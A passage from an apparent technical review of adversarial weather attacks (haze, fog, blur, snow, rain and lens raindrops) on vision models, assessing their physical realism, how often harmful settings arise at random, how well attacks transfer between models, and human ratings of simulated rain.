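Uniform haze kept about three quarters of its effect when the search had tuned it to a classifier other than the one tested, so most of its modest harm was not specific to one model. Varying haze kept only a third to just under half, as expected if much of its harm depends on matching a pattern to one set of parameters. Even so, varying haze tuned to the wrong classifier was four to eleven times as successful as uniform haze tuned to the right one, so some patterns evidently harm several classifiers. The paper does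 not test random haze of the same smoothness, which would show whether finding such patterns requires a search.

### The limits of the uniform search

The low success rates apply to a narrow range of haze, with β between 0 and 0.2 and A between 0.8 and 1. β and A each move up or down by 0.01 in every round, so each can finish at only 11 values, which makes 121 combinations. A researcher could try all of them on every photograph without using gradients, then test much denser haze. Dense enough uniform fog would defeat any classifier because it turns the whole picture grey.

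The results also do not show how much the search contributed. The starting haze (β = 0.1) may already have caused some of the errors, but Gao and colleagues give no success rate for it.

It is also impossible to tell how dense a β of 0.2 is, because the paper gives it no unit of length. The share of light that gets through depends only on the product βd. Suppose the true distance D, in metres, is s times the estimated depth d. Then

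βd = (β/s) · D

The scattering coefficient in the real scene is β/s per metre, and the visibility is about 3s/β. For a β of 0.1, this gives:

- 30 metres if one unit of estimated depth stands for 1 metre
- 300 metres if it stands for 10 metres
- 3 kilometres if it stands for 100 metres, which is too clear to count as fog

The hazy picture is the same in all three cases. Because the depth estimates are relative, s can change from one photograph to the next, so the same β may correspond to dense fog in one and faint haze in another. If the estimates are proportional to the true distances, one known distance in each photograph is enough to determine s. If they instead contain an offset (D = s·d + c), even the "uniform" version doesn't correspond exactly to uniform fog.

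The comparison in the table still holds despite this problem, because both versions use the same depths. It shows that nearly all of the attack's success within this range comes from the freedom to arrange the haze, whatever visibility the range represents.

### How quickly fog changes from place to place

Real fog is not uniform, so allowing some variation makes the simulator more realistic. Gao and colleagues argue that density and brightness vary smoothly in real scenes. They do not give the width of their filters or cite measurements of how quickly fog density changes with distance. Comparing those two figures would show whether their patterns could form in air. Measuring the change in density would require instruments at many distances from each other, or one fast instrument in a steady wind, to find the typical difference in density at each distance.

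According to turbulence theory, the typical difference in a quantity carried by well-mixed turbulent air grows roughly with the cube root of the distance between two points. If fog density typically differs by 50% between points 100 metres apart, it should differ by about 5% between points 10 centimetres apart, because the distance is 1,000 times smaller and the cube root of 1,000 is 10.

A camera records the average density along each line of sight, which removes most of this fine variation. In a photograph 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, neighbouring pixels are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres. Each line of sight passes through about 200 parcels of air of that size, so the averages for two neighbouring pixels differ by about 5%/√200, or about 0.4%.

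In the earlier example, a dark car is 20 metres away and visibility is 50 metres. A 0.4% difference in density then changes the brightness by about 0.2 of a step on the 255-step scale, whereas reproducing a typical pixel attack required 4 steps. Over an eighth of the picture's width, or about 3 metres at the car, the same calculation gives a difference of about 6% in average density, which changes the brightness by 3 to 4 steps.

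If this estimate is roughly right, real fog can form a coarse pattern of perhaps 8 by 8 patches at the strength of a pixel attack, but not one that changes from pixel to pixel. The result depends on the assumed 50%, and fog droplets also sink and evaporate, so measurements could change it considerably. The attack's haze can vary much more than this, because β may be anywhere from zero to twice its starting value.

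### Checking the ImageNet-UA fog and blur

The fog attack by Kang and colleagues ignores distance, so it can produce effects that no real fog could, whether uniform or patchy. Suppose that, of two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a tree, one shows the tree 20 metres away and the other shows a hill 500 metres away. Light from the hill crosses 480 metres of air and then practically the same 20 metres as light from the tree, so fog can't let through a noticeably larger share of the hill's light than of the tree's.

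Suppose the attack lets through 50% of the light from the tree, 20 metres away, and 80% of the light from the hill, 500 metres away. The tree requires an average β of 0.035 per metre, a visibility of about 86 metres, while the hill requires an average of 0.00045 per metre, a visibility of almost 7 kilometres. The first 20 metres of fog would already block about half of the hill's light, but the attack blocks only 20%. With a depth map, a researcher could count the edges in an attacked image where the farther object loses less light than the nearer one, and could also stop the search from producing such images.

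The overall distance to the scene also affects how much light fog blocks. Many ImageNet photographs show something close to the camera, such as a dog or an espresso maker. To block half the light from a dog 2 metres away, fog would need a visibility of less than 9 metres. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres would block only 11%.

The blur attack, which Kaufmann and colleagues added in the 2023 revision, has a similar difficulty with camera optics. When a lens with focal length f and f-number N is focused at distance s, it spreads a point at distance D into a disc on the sensor with diameter

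c = f² · |D − s| / (N · D · (s − f))

Every point on a flat wall that faces the camera has the same D and so the same blur, but the attack can blur one part of the wall more than another. In a small car camera with a 6-millimetre lens at f/2, focused at 10 metres, even a very distant point produces a blur disc only 1.8 micrometres wide, which is less than the width of a typical pixel. Such a camera keeps nearly the whole road in focus, and if its lens shifts out of adjustment, the whole road goes out of focus at once.

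With a blur share of 0.3, the mixed image keeps at least 70% of the contrast even in the finest detail, whereas an out-of-focus lens can remove fine detail completely. A thin film of water or grease on the windscreen is a better physical match, because it scatters some of the light and lets the rest through. A film can vary in thickness, so it could blur a wall unevenly.

Even a film could not produce a very fine pattern, because it is too close to the lens to be in focus. If the film is 10 centimetres from the example camera, whose aperture is 3 millimetres wide, each spot on the film affects a region about 1.7 degrees across, or about 6 pixels in a 224-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view. A researcher could use this calculation to set how widely the attack smooths its blur shares.

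### Snow with distance, occlusion and motion

The snow attack on motion estimation by Schmalfuss and colleagues includes much more of the physics. Its video frames come from Sintel, an animated film for which the exact distance of every pixel and the position of the camera are known. For each pair of frames, the simulator works as follows:

1. It scatters 3,000 flakes through the three-dimensional space in front of the camera and gives each a shape from a small library, turned at a random angle.
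2. It makes distant flakes smaller, sets their transparency by distance and applies out-of-focus blur.
3. It lets the flakes fall between the frames and calculates where each one appears, taking the camera's own movement into account.
4. It hides flakes that are behind an object. The change from visible to hidden is slightly gradual, so that a gradient can pass through it.
5. It adds the remaining flakes to both frames.

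The positions in the two frames are

q₁ = P(p + δ₁)

q₂ = P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

Here p is a flake's original position, m is its fall, T accounts for the camera's movement, and P projects a point in space onto the image. The search adjusts the offsets δ₁ and δ₂ as well as each flake's colour and transparency. Changing δ₁ moves a flake in both frames, while changing δ₂ moves it only in the second.

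The search runs for 750 steps and tries to make the program report that nothing is moving. It minimizes the average distance between the reported motion and zero, plus a penalty on the squared offsets. The penalty discourages large offsets without forbidding them, and it is weaker for distant flakes because the same offset is less visible farther away.

Schmalfuss and colleagues measure the damage as the average difference, in pixels, between the motion reported for the clean frames and for the frames with weather. This overstates the error somewhat, because where a flake covers the scene, even a perfect program would report the flake's motion, which counts as a difference.

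In a test with grey particles, optimizing all the settings together raised the figure from 3.80 to 8.32 pixels for RAFT, a widely used program, and from 2.56 to 5.71 for FlowFormer. The next table covers white snow on the full Sintel training set. PCFA, the pixel attack, was the strongest published attack on such programs at the time.

| Program | Random snow, 3,000 flakes | Random snow, 5,000 flakes | Optimized snow, 3,000 flakes | Pixel attack |
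|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 23.42 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 14.62 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 8.67 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 9.81 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 7.91 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 5.53 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Optimization multiplied the effect of the snow by 1.4 to 2.4, so the search still adds harm in a simulator with distance, occlusion and motion. But heavier random snow often did nearly as much harm. RAFT's figure was 9.81 with 5,000 random flakes and 10.32 with 3,000 optimized ones, while FlowNet2's was well above its optimized figure with the 5,000 random flakes. For these programs, the optimized snow is roughly as bad as random snow with two thirds more flakes, which is a much more ordinary condition than the toy model's worst case.

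FlowFormer did worst under the pixel attack and best under snow, which Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute to the detail in its estimates. Accurate programs tend to detect each flake as a small moving object, while less accurate ones spread its motion over a larger part of the picture. A ranking based on pixel noise would therefore mislead anyone choosing a program for snowy conditions.

Fog did much less damage. Schmalfuss and colleagues built it from 60 large clouds, so the search could adjust only about 300 numbers, compared with about 24,000 for snow, and it could not change how the clouds moved between frames. Optimized fog shifted the estimates of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer by less than one pixel on average. There is no evidence that the search made the fog more harmful, since random fog had a larger effect on every program, although it was tested on a different selection of frames.

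Training on random snow also helped against optimized rain and sparks, but hardly changed the results for fog. With snow in half of its Sintel training frames, RAFT's figure fell from 8.02 to 5.96 under rain and from 8.47 to 5.68 under sparks. Adding snow to all the frames helped slightly more against snow but made RAFT less accurate on one of the two standard Sintel tests.

### What the snow search can still change

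Some of the remaining freedoms are hard to justify physically. The offset δ₂ lets two neighbouring flakes move in different directions, although they are in nearly the same air. The search can also give each flake its own colour and transparency, although real flakes in one place are made of the same ice and lit by the same sky. White flakes in this simulator can only brighten the picture, whereas a real flake often looks dark against a bright sky.

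Most of the harm would remain without these freedoms. In the test with grey particles, Schmalfuss and colleagues also ran a search that could change only the starting positions, leaving each particle's colour, transparency and motion as they were. RAFT's figure rose from 3.80 to 7.39 and FlowFormer's from 2.56 to 5.33. Across the six programs, this restricted search produced 79% to 93% of the increase from the joint search.

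A snowflake can be anywhere in the air, so these arrangements are physically possible, unlike fog that varies from pixel to pixel. They may still be very improbable. The simulation also covers only two frames, so the flakes don't have to stay in a harmful arrangement any longer than that.

The search also does not always find the most harmful snow. For FlowFormer, optimizing only colour and transparency gave 5.84, slightly more than the 5.71 from optimizing everything. The joint search could have reached at least 5.84 by leaving the positions unchanged. It also fell short for SpyNet and FlowNetCRobust, perhaps because it used much smaller steps. The worst snow this simulator can produce is therefore more harmful than the published figures indicate.

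### Fog learned from photographs

A simulator can also learn what fog looks like from photographs rather than from an equation. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, did this to attack programs that predict a steering-wheel angle from a road image. They used CycleGAN, which trains one network to add fog to clear pictures and another to remove it. Training penalizes these networks if a picture passed through both doesn't return to its original form. Two more networks learn to tell the generated pictures from real photographs. The foggy examples were about 3,700 photographs taken in and around Zurich.

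They then added a reward for changing the steering angle:

L = (1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · (θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|)

N is the steering program, φ is the network that adds fog, θ is the desired change, set to 0.5 radians, and α is a weight, set to 0.2. Unlike in the other attacks, the search takes place during training. Afterwards, one fixed network adds fog to any picture.

Compared with fog from an ordinary CycleGAN, the tuned fog changed the steering angle by an average of 1.09 radians for a program called AutoPilot and 0.76 radians for one from the company Comma AI. One radian is about 57 degrees at the steering wheel, which in a typical car turns the front wheels by about 4 degrees, enough for a bend with a radius of roughly 40 metres. The comparison lacks a control because two ordinary CycleGANs trained separately would also produce somewhat different fog, and the paper does not report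 how much the steering angle changes between them.

The support for realism here is that the fog had to resemble real photographs closely enough to pass the judging networks. The method has no depth map and no rule about scattering, so it could learn any difference between the Zurich photographs and the clear ones, which were taken with a different camera on different roads. In a small check with ten people, on average about 48% found the tuned fog real enough compared with the Zurich photographs.

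The reward for harm also conflicts directly with realism. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that raising α to 0.5 left the image quality "completely wrecked". With θ at zero, the system soon optimized for steering error at the expense of the fog's appearance. The published images thus depend on a balance between harm and realism that the researchers chose partly by eye.

Training on the tuned fog reduced the deviation it caused from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot, and from 1.88 to 0.20 for the Comma AI program. The test fog came from the same method as the training fog, so these results don't show whether the programs became robust to fog in general. Finding out would require training a new fog network against the retrained programs, or testing them on real foggy roads.

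### Fog seen from above

FogFool, the attack on aerial and satellite photographs by Zhuang and colleagues, succeeds on nearly every image but has weaker support for its realism. The missing depth map matters less here than in a street scene, since everything on the ground is almost equally far from an aircraft. The problem is in the formula for the final image:

x′ = 0.4 x + 0.6 F,  with F = 0.8 C + 0.2

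C is the fog pattern that the search adjusts. In the fog equation, F replaces the fog's brightness A, and the transmission t is 0.4 at every pixel, so the fog has the same density everywhere. Patches that look thicker or thinner differ only in brightness, and they all hide the ground equally. Real thick fog hides more of the ground than thin fog does.

The light on the fog would have to change over very short distances to produce the pattern physically. In the smaller collection, one pixel covers about 35 centimetres of ground after resizing. The smoothing filter is about 25 centimetres wide at that scale, and after 20 passes the earliest changes have spread over about a metre. Cloud shadows can darken part of a fog bank, but not with detail this fine. The pattern also differs between colour channels, although fog droplets scatter red, green and blue light almost equally.

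Zhuang and colleagues support their use of "plausible" only with the cloud-like noise at the start of the search, the smoothing, and the natural look of their examples. They did not ask people to judge the images or compare them with aerial photographs of real fog. Transfer to unseen classifiers, the strongest result in the attack's favour, was also less consistent on the smaller collection than on the larger one. On the smaller collection, the attack misled the five unseen classifiers 42% to 59% of the time, and at least one ordinary pixel attack did better against three of them.

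### Rain with few settings

By contrast, the rain attack by Hu and colleagues does great harm with only a few settings. Besides misleading CLIP, it reduced the scores of image-captioning models by 22 to 34 points. Limiting a search to a few settings therefore does not always remove the harm.

The size of the allowed changes may explain part of the result. When the search could adjust only the visibility of a fixed layer of rain, it succeeded on at most 12.7% of images for one version of CLIP. When it could also adjust the remaining settings, success reached 57.7%. Across the four versions, the full attack lowered accuracy by 39 to 62 percentage points. The loss was 27 to 45 points without the lights and 12 to 20 points without the detailed rain.

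The lighting is the less realistic component. The simulator multiplies the picture by

G = 0.5 L + 0.5

where L is the sum of several round pools of light. Where no pool reaches, L is zero and the picture has half its original brightness. This could resemble a wet street under lamps at night. A rain cloud by day does nearly the opposite, because it spreads the sunlight and makes the lighting more even.

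The attack does not use distance either, although distant rain merges into a haze and only nearby drops form clear streaks. It presumably also adds rain to some indoor scenes, since the 30 categories of test pictures include beds, toilets and pizzas.

Hu and colleagues call the rain physically plausible because its settings have physical names, such as streak length and direction, and because penalties keep the result similar to the clean photograph. Those penalties favour rain that changes the picture little, but they do not ensure that it looks or behaves like real rain. The paper reports no human study or comparison with photographs of rain.

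Ordinary weather also harms models of this kind. In *WeatherReasonSeg*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline the object matching a written description. They used depth maps to add fog, rain and snow at light, moderate and heavy levels, without searching for harmful settings. They found an average accuracy loss of 15% compared with clear pictures. They also built a test from real photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

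Hu and colleagues could run a similar control with their own simulator by drawing the rain and light settings at random 1,000 times for each of their 300 photographs. This would take 300,000 runs of a fairly small model and would show how often rain within the same limits causes a failure when the settings are not chosen by a search.

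## How rare are the harmful settings?

Successful attacks show that harmful settings exist, but not how common they are. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) treats this as a statistical question about the proportion of randomly drawn settings that make the model fail. That proportion applies to real weather only if the simulator's random draws resemble it.

### Random and optimized snow from one simulator

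Kaufmann and colleagues compared random and optimized snow on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. They optimized snow against each classifier in turn and tested all four on the result. ViT-small and Swin-small are transformers, which relate patches of the image to each other. This Swin-small had also been trained to resist pixel noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier tested | Clean | Random snow | Optimized on ResNet-50 | Optimized on ViT-small | Optimized on ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Optimized on Swin-small |
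|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 38.1 | 32.1 | 29.2 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 0.8 | 50.2 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 63.6 |
| Swin-small | 71.1 | 71.7 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |

Random snow changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and two of the classifiers did slightly better with it. Snow optimized against the classifier under test reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less. Harmful snow therefore exists for nearly every photograph, but random sampling rarely produces it.

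In the benchmark's main results, optimized snow reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 3.1% in the 1,000-photograph test. Luck in the starting settings can't explain the difference, since the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across five repeats of the benchmark. The search in the 1,000-photograph test was probably weaker. Only that test includes a figure for random snow, so the like-for-like comparison is between 74.8% accuracy with random snow and 3.1% with optimized snow.

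The comparison is fair only if the random snow is as strong as the budget allows. Kaufmann and colleagues describe its settings as "randomly initialized" but don't give their size. If the settings start well within the budget, the random snow is fainter than the optimized snow could be, and part of the gap between the two comes from strength. Scaling every random draw up to the full budget would remove this doubt.

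How much the search adds also depends on the simulator. ResNet-50 scored 6.3% against the kaleidoscope attack's coloured polygons with random settings and 4.3% with optimized ones, so almost any setting is harmful. Against an attack on the JPEG compression code, it scored 74.3% with random settings and 0% with optimized ones. Snow is much closer to the JPEG attack. The test did not include fog or blur, so the share of their settings that is harmful remains unknown.

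### A thousand random tries

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a random search with 1,000 tries per photograph. Accuracy averaged 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search across the eight core attacks, of which only snow is weather. They don't name the model they tested, but it is unlikely to be the ResNet-50 in the table, whose average accuracy on the same attacks had already fallen to 56.4% after a single random draw.

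These two figures limit the harmful share. In at least 66.9% of cases (one photograph with one attack), the gradient search found a failure that 1,000 random tries had missed. If the tries were independent and 0.3% of the settings were harmful, all 1,000 would miss only 5% of the time. Most of these cases must therefore have a harmful share below about 0.3%. It could be one in 1,000 or one in 10⁵⁶. In the toy model with n coin-tossed cells, the chance of at least half the worst harm is at most exp(−n/8). With 47 cells, that chance is already below 0.3%.

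Random draws find much more of the harm when there are only one or two settings. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, compared one random draw with a grid search over the whole range, using 1,000 very small photographs from CIFAR-10. For an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy was:

| Change to the image | Random draw | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Brightness and contrast | 92.7% | 72.6% |
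| Rotation by up to 35 degrees | 76.8% | 26.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 1.0% |

Width is the only blur setting here, and most widths in the range make the classifier fail. The worst rotation is much worse than a typical one, but harmful angles are common enough that a few random tries would often find one.

### Raindrops at chosen and random positions

Raindrops on a lens fall between these extremes, with perhaps a few dozen settings. Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, simulate each drop as a patch of blur with a slight fish-eye distortion, shaped from a circle and an oval. The experimenter fixes the number and size of the drops, and the search chooses their positions:

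1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of a picture with the most influence on the classifier's answer.
2. Draw several candidate positions at random within those parts.
3. Simulate a drop at each candidate position and measure the classifier's accuracy.
4. Keep the drop that lowers accuracy the most, then repeat the process for the next drop.

The result is one pattern for all photographs of a class. An attacker would print it on a translucent sticker and put the sticker over the camera lens. But the published accuracies come from simulated drops on existing photographs, so they don't measure how well a printed sticker would work.

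In one example, accuracy fell to 97% of its level without drops when the drops were placed randomly, 76% with a more harmful arrangement, and 40% with the chosen positions. Guesmi and colleagues call the random placement "natural rain". A single random arrangement can't show how often random drops do serious harm. For that, they would need to report the accuracy for perhaps 1,000 random arrangements.

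By a rough calculation, if the parts marked by Grad-CAM cover half the picture, the chance that 20 random drops all land inside them is about one in a million. If they cover a quarter, it is about one in a trillion. But heavier rain makes up for poor placement, since an average of 20 out of 40 random drops land inside the marked half. The snow tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues showed the same trade-off between the amount of weather and its placement.

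Drops on a lens also stay in place while the scene changes, whereas the arrangement of falling flakes changes almost at once. Because the AdvRain pattern works on many photographs of the same class, a harmful arrangement of drops could cause errors for many seconds.

An experiment with real water suggests that harmful drops may be fairly common. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, sprayed drops at random on a sheet of glass and held it between a camera and a computer screen displaying photographs. For each photograph, they moved and turned the glass at random while recording five seconds of video. At least one frame misled the classifier for 92% of the photographs in a general collection, and for 54% and 59% in two collections of traffic signs.

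These are rates per video. If the camera took 30 frames a second, each video had 150 frames, and a result of 92% could mean that anywhere from 0.6% to 92% of all frames failed. The lower figure assumes that one frame failed in each video counted in the 92%. Even that rate would make errors routine for a camera in the rain. But Liu and colleagues give no figure for dry glass, so some of the errors may come from filming a screen.

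Training the classifiers on simulated drops that a search had made harmful reduced the share of photographs that real drops could spoil from 92% to 69% in the general collection, and from 54% to 27% and 59% to 37% for the signs. The simulated drops must therefore have something in common with real ones. Training on random simulated drops might have helped just as much, but this was not tested.

### Snow optimized against another model

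The snow table also shows how much of the harm transfers between classifiers. Compared with random snow, snow optimized against ResNet-50 lowers the accuracy of ViT-small by 23 percentage points and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny by 16. These drops are 30% and 20% of those caused by attacking each classifier directly. ResNet-50 is more vulnerable to transfer, as snow optimized against other classifiers causes 51% to 64% of the drop from a direct attack.

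Part of the harm is therefore not specific to one set of parameters. In every case, the most harmful transferred snow had been optimized against Swin-small, the classifier trained against pixel noise. Such training makes a classifier harder to mislead with faint patterns, so the snow may have had to cover the object itself, which would hinder any classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

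FogFool also misled classifiers that were not used in its search. Zhuang and colleagues examined which wrong labels the direct attacks produced. ResNet50 tended to label images "golf course" and DenseNet201 "river", but all the classifiers mostly misclassified chaparral, a dense scrubland, as forest, which suggests that they share a weakness.

Transfer between models does not make the pattern more likely to occur in nature. Transfer measures how much the harmful settings of two models overlap, and the overlap can be large even if both sets are tiny. Suppose two classifiers in the toy model agree on the harmful direction in 60% of 1,024 cells. The worst pattern for the first lowers the second's score by about 205 units, compared with a typical random shift of 32. This small amount of agreement is enough for strong transfer, but random weather would reach 205 less than once in 800 million draws.

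Transfer does affect the consequences if such weather occurs, because a fleet with several kinds of classifier can't rely on one to catch another's mistakes when the same snow misleads them all.

### Why the rankings reverse

The choice between random and optimized tests can also change which model looks best. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50 on their core attacks, using both random and optimized settings. They also reported each model's error on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 common distortions, including weather and blur, at five strengths, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). DeepAugment and Mixup, like AugMix, vary the training images without an attack.

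| Training | Accuracy, random versions | Accuracy, optimized versions | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% | 69.2 |
| Against pixel noise, limited in total size | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |
| Against pixel noise, limited at each pixel | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |

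The two models trained against optimized pixel noise do best on the optimized attacks and worst on the random versions. On a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, the models' ImageNet-C ranking has a correlation of 0.89 with their ranking on the random versions and −0.66 with their ranking on the optimized attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues write in the table's caption that ImageNet-C results correlate with results on the optimized attacks, but this is probably a slip, because their main text correctly links ImageNet-C to the non-optimized attacks.

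The reversal is explained by the models' accuracy on clean photographs. The standard model recognizes 76.1% of them, while the two trained against pixel noise recognize 56.1% and 54.5%. Random distortion lowers the standard model's accuracy by 20.9 percentage points and that of the other two by only 12.9 and 13.9. Training against pixel noise makes the models less sensitive to random distortion, but they lose more accuracy on clean photographs than they gain from that reduced sensitivity.

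How often harmful patterns occur then determines which model is better. Suppose that a share q of pictures has optimized distortion and the rest have random distortion. The standard model leads the first specially trained model by 12.0 points on the random pictures and trails it by 12.3 on the optimized ones, so they are equally accurate when

12.0 (1 − q) = 12.3 q

This gives q = 49%. The standard model makes fewer errors unless patterns as harmful as the optimized ones occur naturally in about half of all pictures.

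Other tests do not always show a reversal. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models and found that training against optimized pixel changes usually improved accuracy under small random changes too, but again lowered clean accuracy. In the PRoA tests by Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, training against pixel noise raised accuracy under random blur from 18.1% to 42.9%, but lowered it from 92.7% to 73.9% under random changes of brightness and contrast. Developers can't infer the effect on accuracy in fog or snow from either result, so they have to measure it.

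### How many samples would bound the share

To measure the harmful share for one photograph, a researcher fixes the distribution of the weather settings, draws n of them independently, and counts how often the model fails. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run without failures therefore rules out a share of p or more, with an error probability of at most α, once

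n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p), or about ln(1/α)/p for small p

At 95% confidence, this is about 3/p.

| Harmful share to rule out | Draws without failure, 95% confidence | Draws without failure, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

The test still gives an upper limit on p with a few failures, but the limit is higher. At 95% confidence, it rises from 3/n with no failures to 4.7/n with one and 10.5/n with five.

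The number of draws needed to estimate a rare failure rate depends on the formula used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires ln(2/α)/(2ε²) draws to estimate p to within ε with confidence 1 − α. For a margin of one in a million at 95% confidence, this is 1.8 trillion draws instead of 3 million, because the inequality does not account for failures being rare.

A researcher also can't keep adding draws and stop as soon as the result looks good, since that favours lucky runs. The PRoA method allows for repeated checking by using a wider margin:

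ε(n) = √[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n]

Here δ is the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion. The method accepts a photograph when the estimated share of harmful settings plus ε(n) is at most 5%, rejects it when the estimate minus ε(n) exceeds 5%, and otherwise samples more settings. It counts a setting as harmful if any class score changes by at least half the gap between the top two scores, so it may reject a photograph whose label never changes.

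With δ set to one in 10 billion, the method averaged 2,420 to 9,950 draws per ImageNet photograph, depending on the network and the type of change. For blur, at most 30% of the photographs passed on any of the four networks. One ResNet-50 processed about 370 draws a second on a desktop computer. At that speed, ruling out a share of one in a million would take over two hours per photograph.

Direct sampling is infeasible for the rarest patterns. Ruling out a harmful share of 3 in 10⁵⁶ would take about 10⁵⁶ draws, and *RoMA* (2021) rejects the approach for extremely sparse failures in general. Rare-event simulation can estimate much smaller probabilities than direct sampling can, if the researcher can steer it towards the failures.

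The attack itself can also provide a rough estimate. Gilmer et al. relate random and adversarial failures through the error set, which contains every input that the model gets wrong. Random tests measure how often a draw lands in this set, and attacks measure how close its nearest point is. If the edge of the set is nearly flat and the settings vary independently, each with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, then

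p = Φ(−D/σ)

D is the distance from the average settings to the nearest failure, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 1,000 settings, a typical random draw is about 32σ from the average. If D is a tenth of that distance, about 8 in 10,000 random draws fail. If D is a fifth of it, about one in 8 billion fails.

A researcher can estimate D by lowering the budget until the search stops finding failures. But if a weak search misses the nearest failure, the estimate of D will be too large and that of p far too small. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that the approximations in existing probabilistic methods can understate the share of harmful inputs.

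Testers can avoid some of this work by drawing a new photograph with each weather setting. Three million pictures without a failure then bound the average failure rate at one in a million, but the rate at a particular place can be much higher. If the model fails in 1% of snowfalls at one junction and never elsewhere, and that junction supplies one picture in 100,000, the average rate is one in 10 million. A car that passes the junction every day in winter would still encounter the failure on about one in every 100 snowy trips.

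## Do people take simulated weather for real weather?

Most studies of perceived realism have looked at rain, usually without optimizing it against a model. Their scores therefore measure how realistic the simulators are, not how adversarial optimization affects realism. A few small studies have shown optimized weather to participants.

### Rain at a known rate

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) describes a simulator that adds rain to a photograph at a chosen rate, from 5 to more than 300 millimetres per hour. Halder and colleagues call rain of about 10 millimetres per hour moderate and rain of more than 50 heavy. Outside the tropics, rates above 200 usually last only a few minutes.

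Most drops are too far from the camera to fill a pixel, and together they dim the scene as fog does. The share of light that gets through is

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

R is the rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance, which has to be in kilometres for the results to make sense. Under the WMO's 5% definition, visibility is about 2 kilometres at 10 millimetres per hour and 700 metres at 50. For nearer drops, the simulator calculates each drop's path while the shutter is open, picks a matching streak from a library, and adjusts the streak's brightness to the light around the drop.

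To check the result, the researchers asked 35 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in 30 images, including six real photographs of rain, on a five-point scale. A follow-up, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020), added a CycleGAN, the kind of generative network that Machiraju and Balasubramanian used for fog. It also combined the two methods by drawing physics-based rain on top of the network's images. For this study, 67 people rated 42 images, again six of each kind. The table shows ratings from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest).

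| Rain | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Generative network | – | 0.68 |
| Network and physics combined | – | 0.52 |
| Physics-based simulator | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Three older simulators | 0.41, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.23, 0.08 |

Even real rain scored below 0.8, so a simulator should be judged against that score. The network came close, but its images contain physical errors. One shows a pole's reflection in the middle of a street where there is no pole.

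The network can't control the amount of rain. Adding physics-based rain to its images makes this possible, but lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.52. Testers who need a known rain rate to look up how often such rain falls must therefore accept rain that people find less convincing.

In a second survey, 52 of the participants said which features had influenced them. For real photographs, the main ones were falling rain and wetness. The network, which had learned from photographs of wet streets with no visible falling rain, conveyed wetness well but little falling rain. The physics-based simulator did the reverse. The network's high score suggests that people forgive missing drops more readily than a dry road. This makes ratings of optimized rain harder to interpret, because a search over the streaks does not make the road any wetter, and viewers may reject the image for that reason alone.

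Ratings from different studies are also hard to compare. All four simulators in both studies scored 23% to 33% lower in the second, while real photographs scored about the same. The 2020 participants also saw the network's images, which may have made the other simulations look worse, but the two studies also used different participants and scenes.

### An AI model as a second judge

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presented CascadeRS, a simulator that adds reflections to the road, then puddles, fog and streaks. The team recruited 77 people online to compare it with three alternatives: the physics-based simulator by Halder and colleagues, an older set called Cityscapes-Rain, and TPSeNCE, a generative network.

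In one task, people rated single images. In another, they ranked four rainy versions of the same street, and each version earned 4, 2, 1 or 0 points by rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, also judged the images. The next table gives average ratings, calculated from the published distributions, and average points per street. The paper mentions 14 streets, but the published totals are consistent with 12.

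| Rain | People, rating | Gemini, rating | People, ranking | Gemini, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.72 | 0.75 | – | – |
| TPSeNCE | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CascadeRS | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
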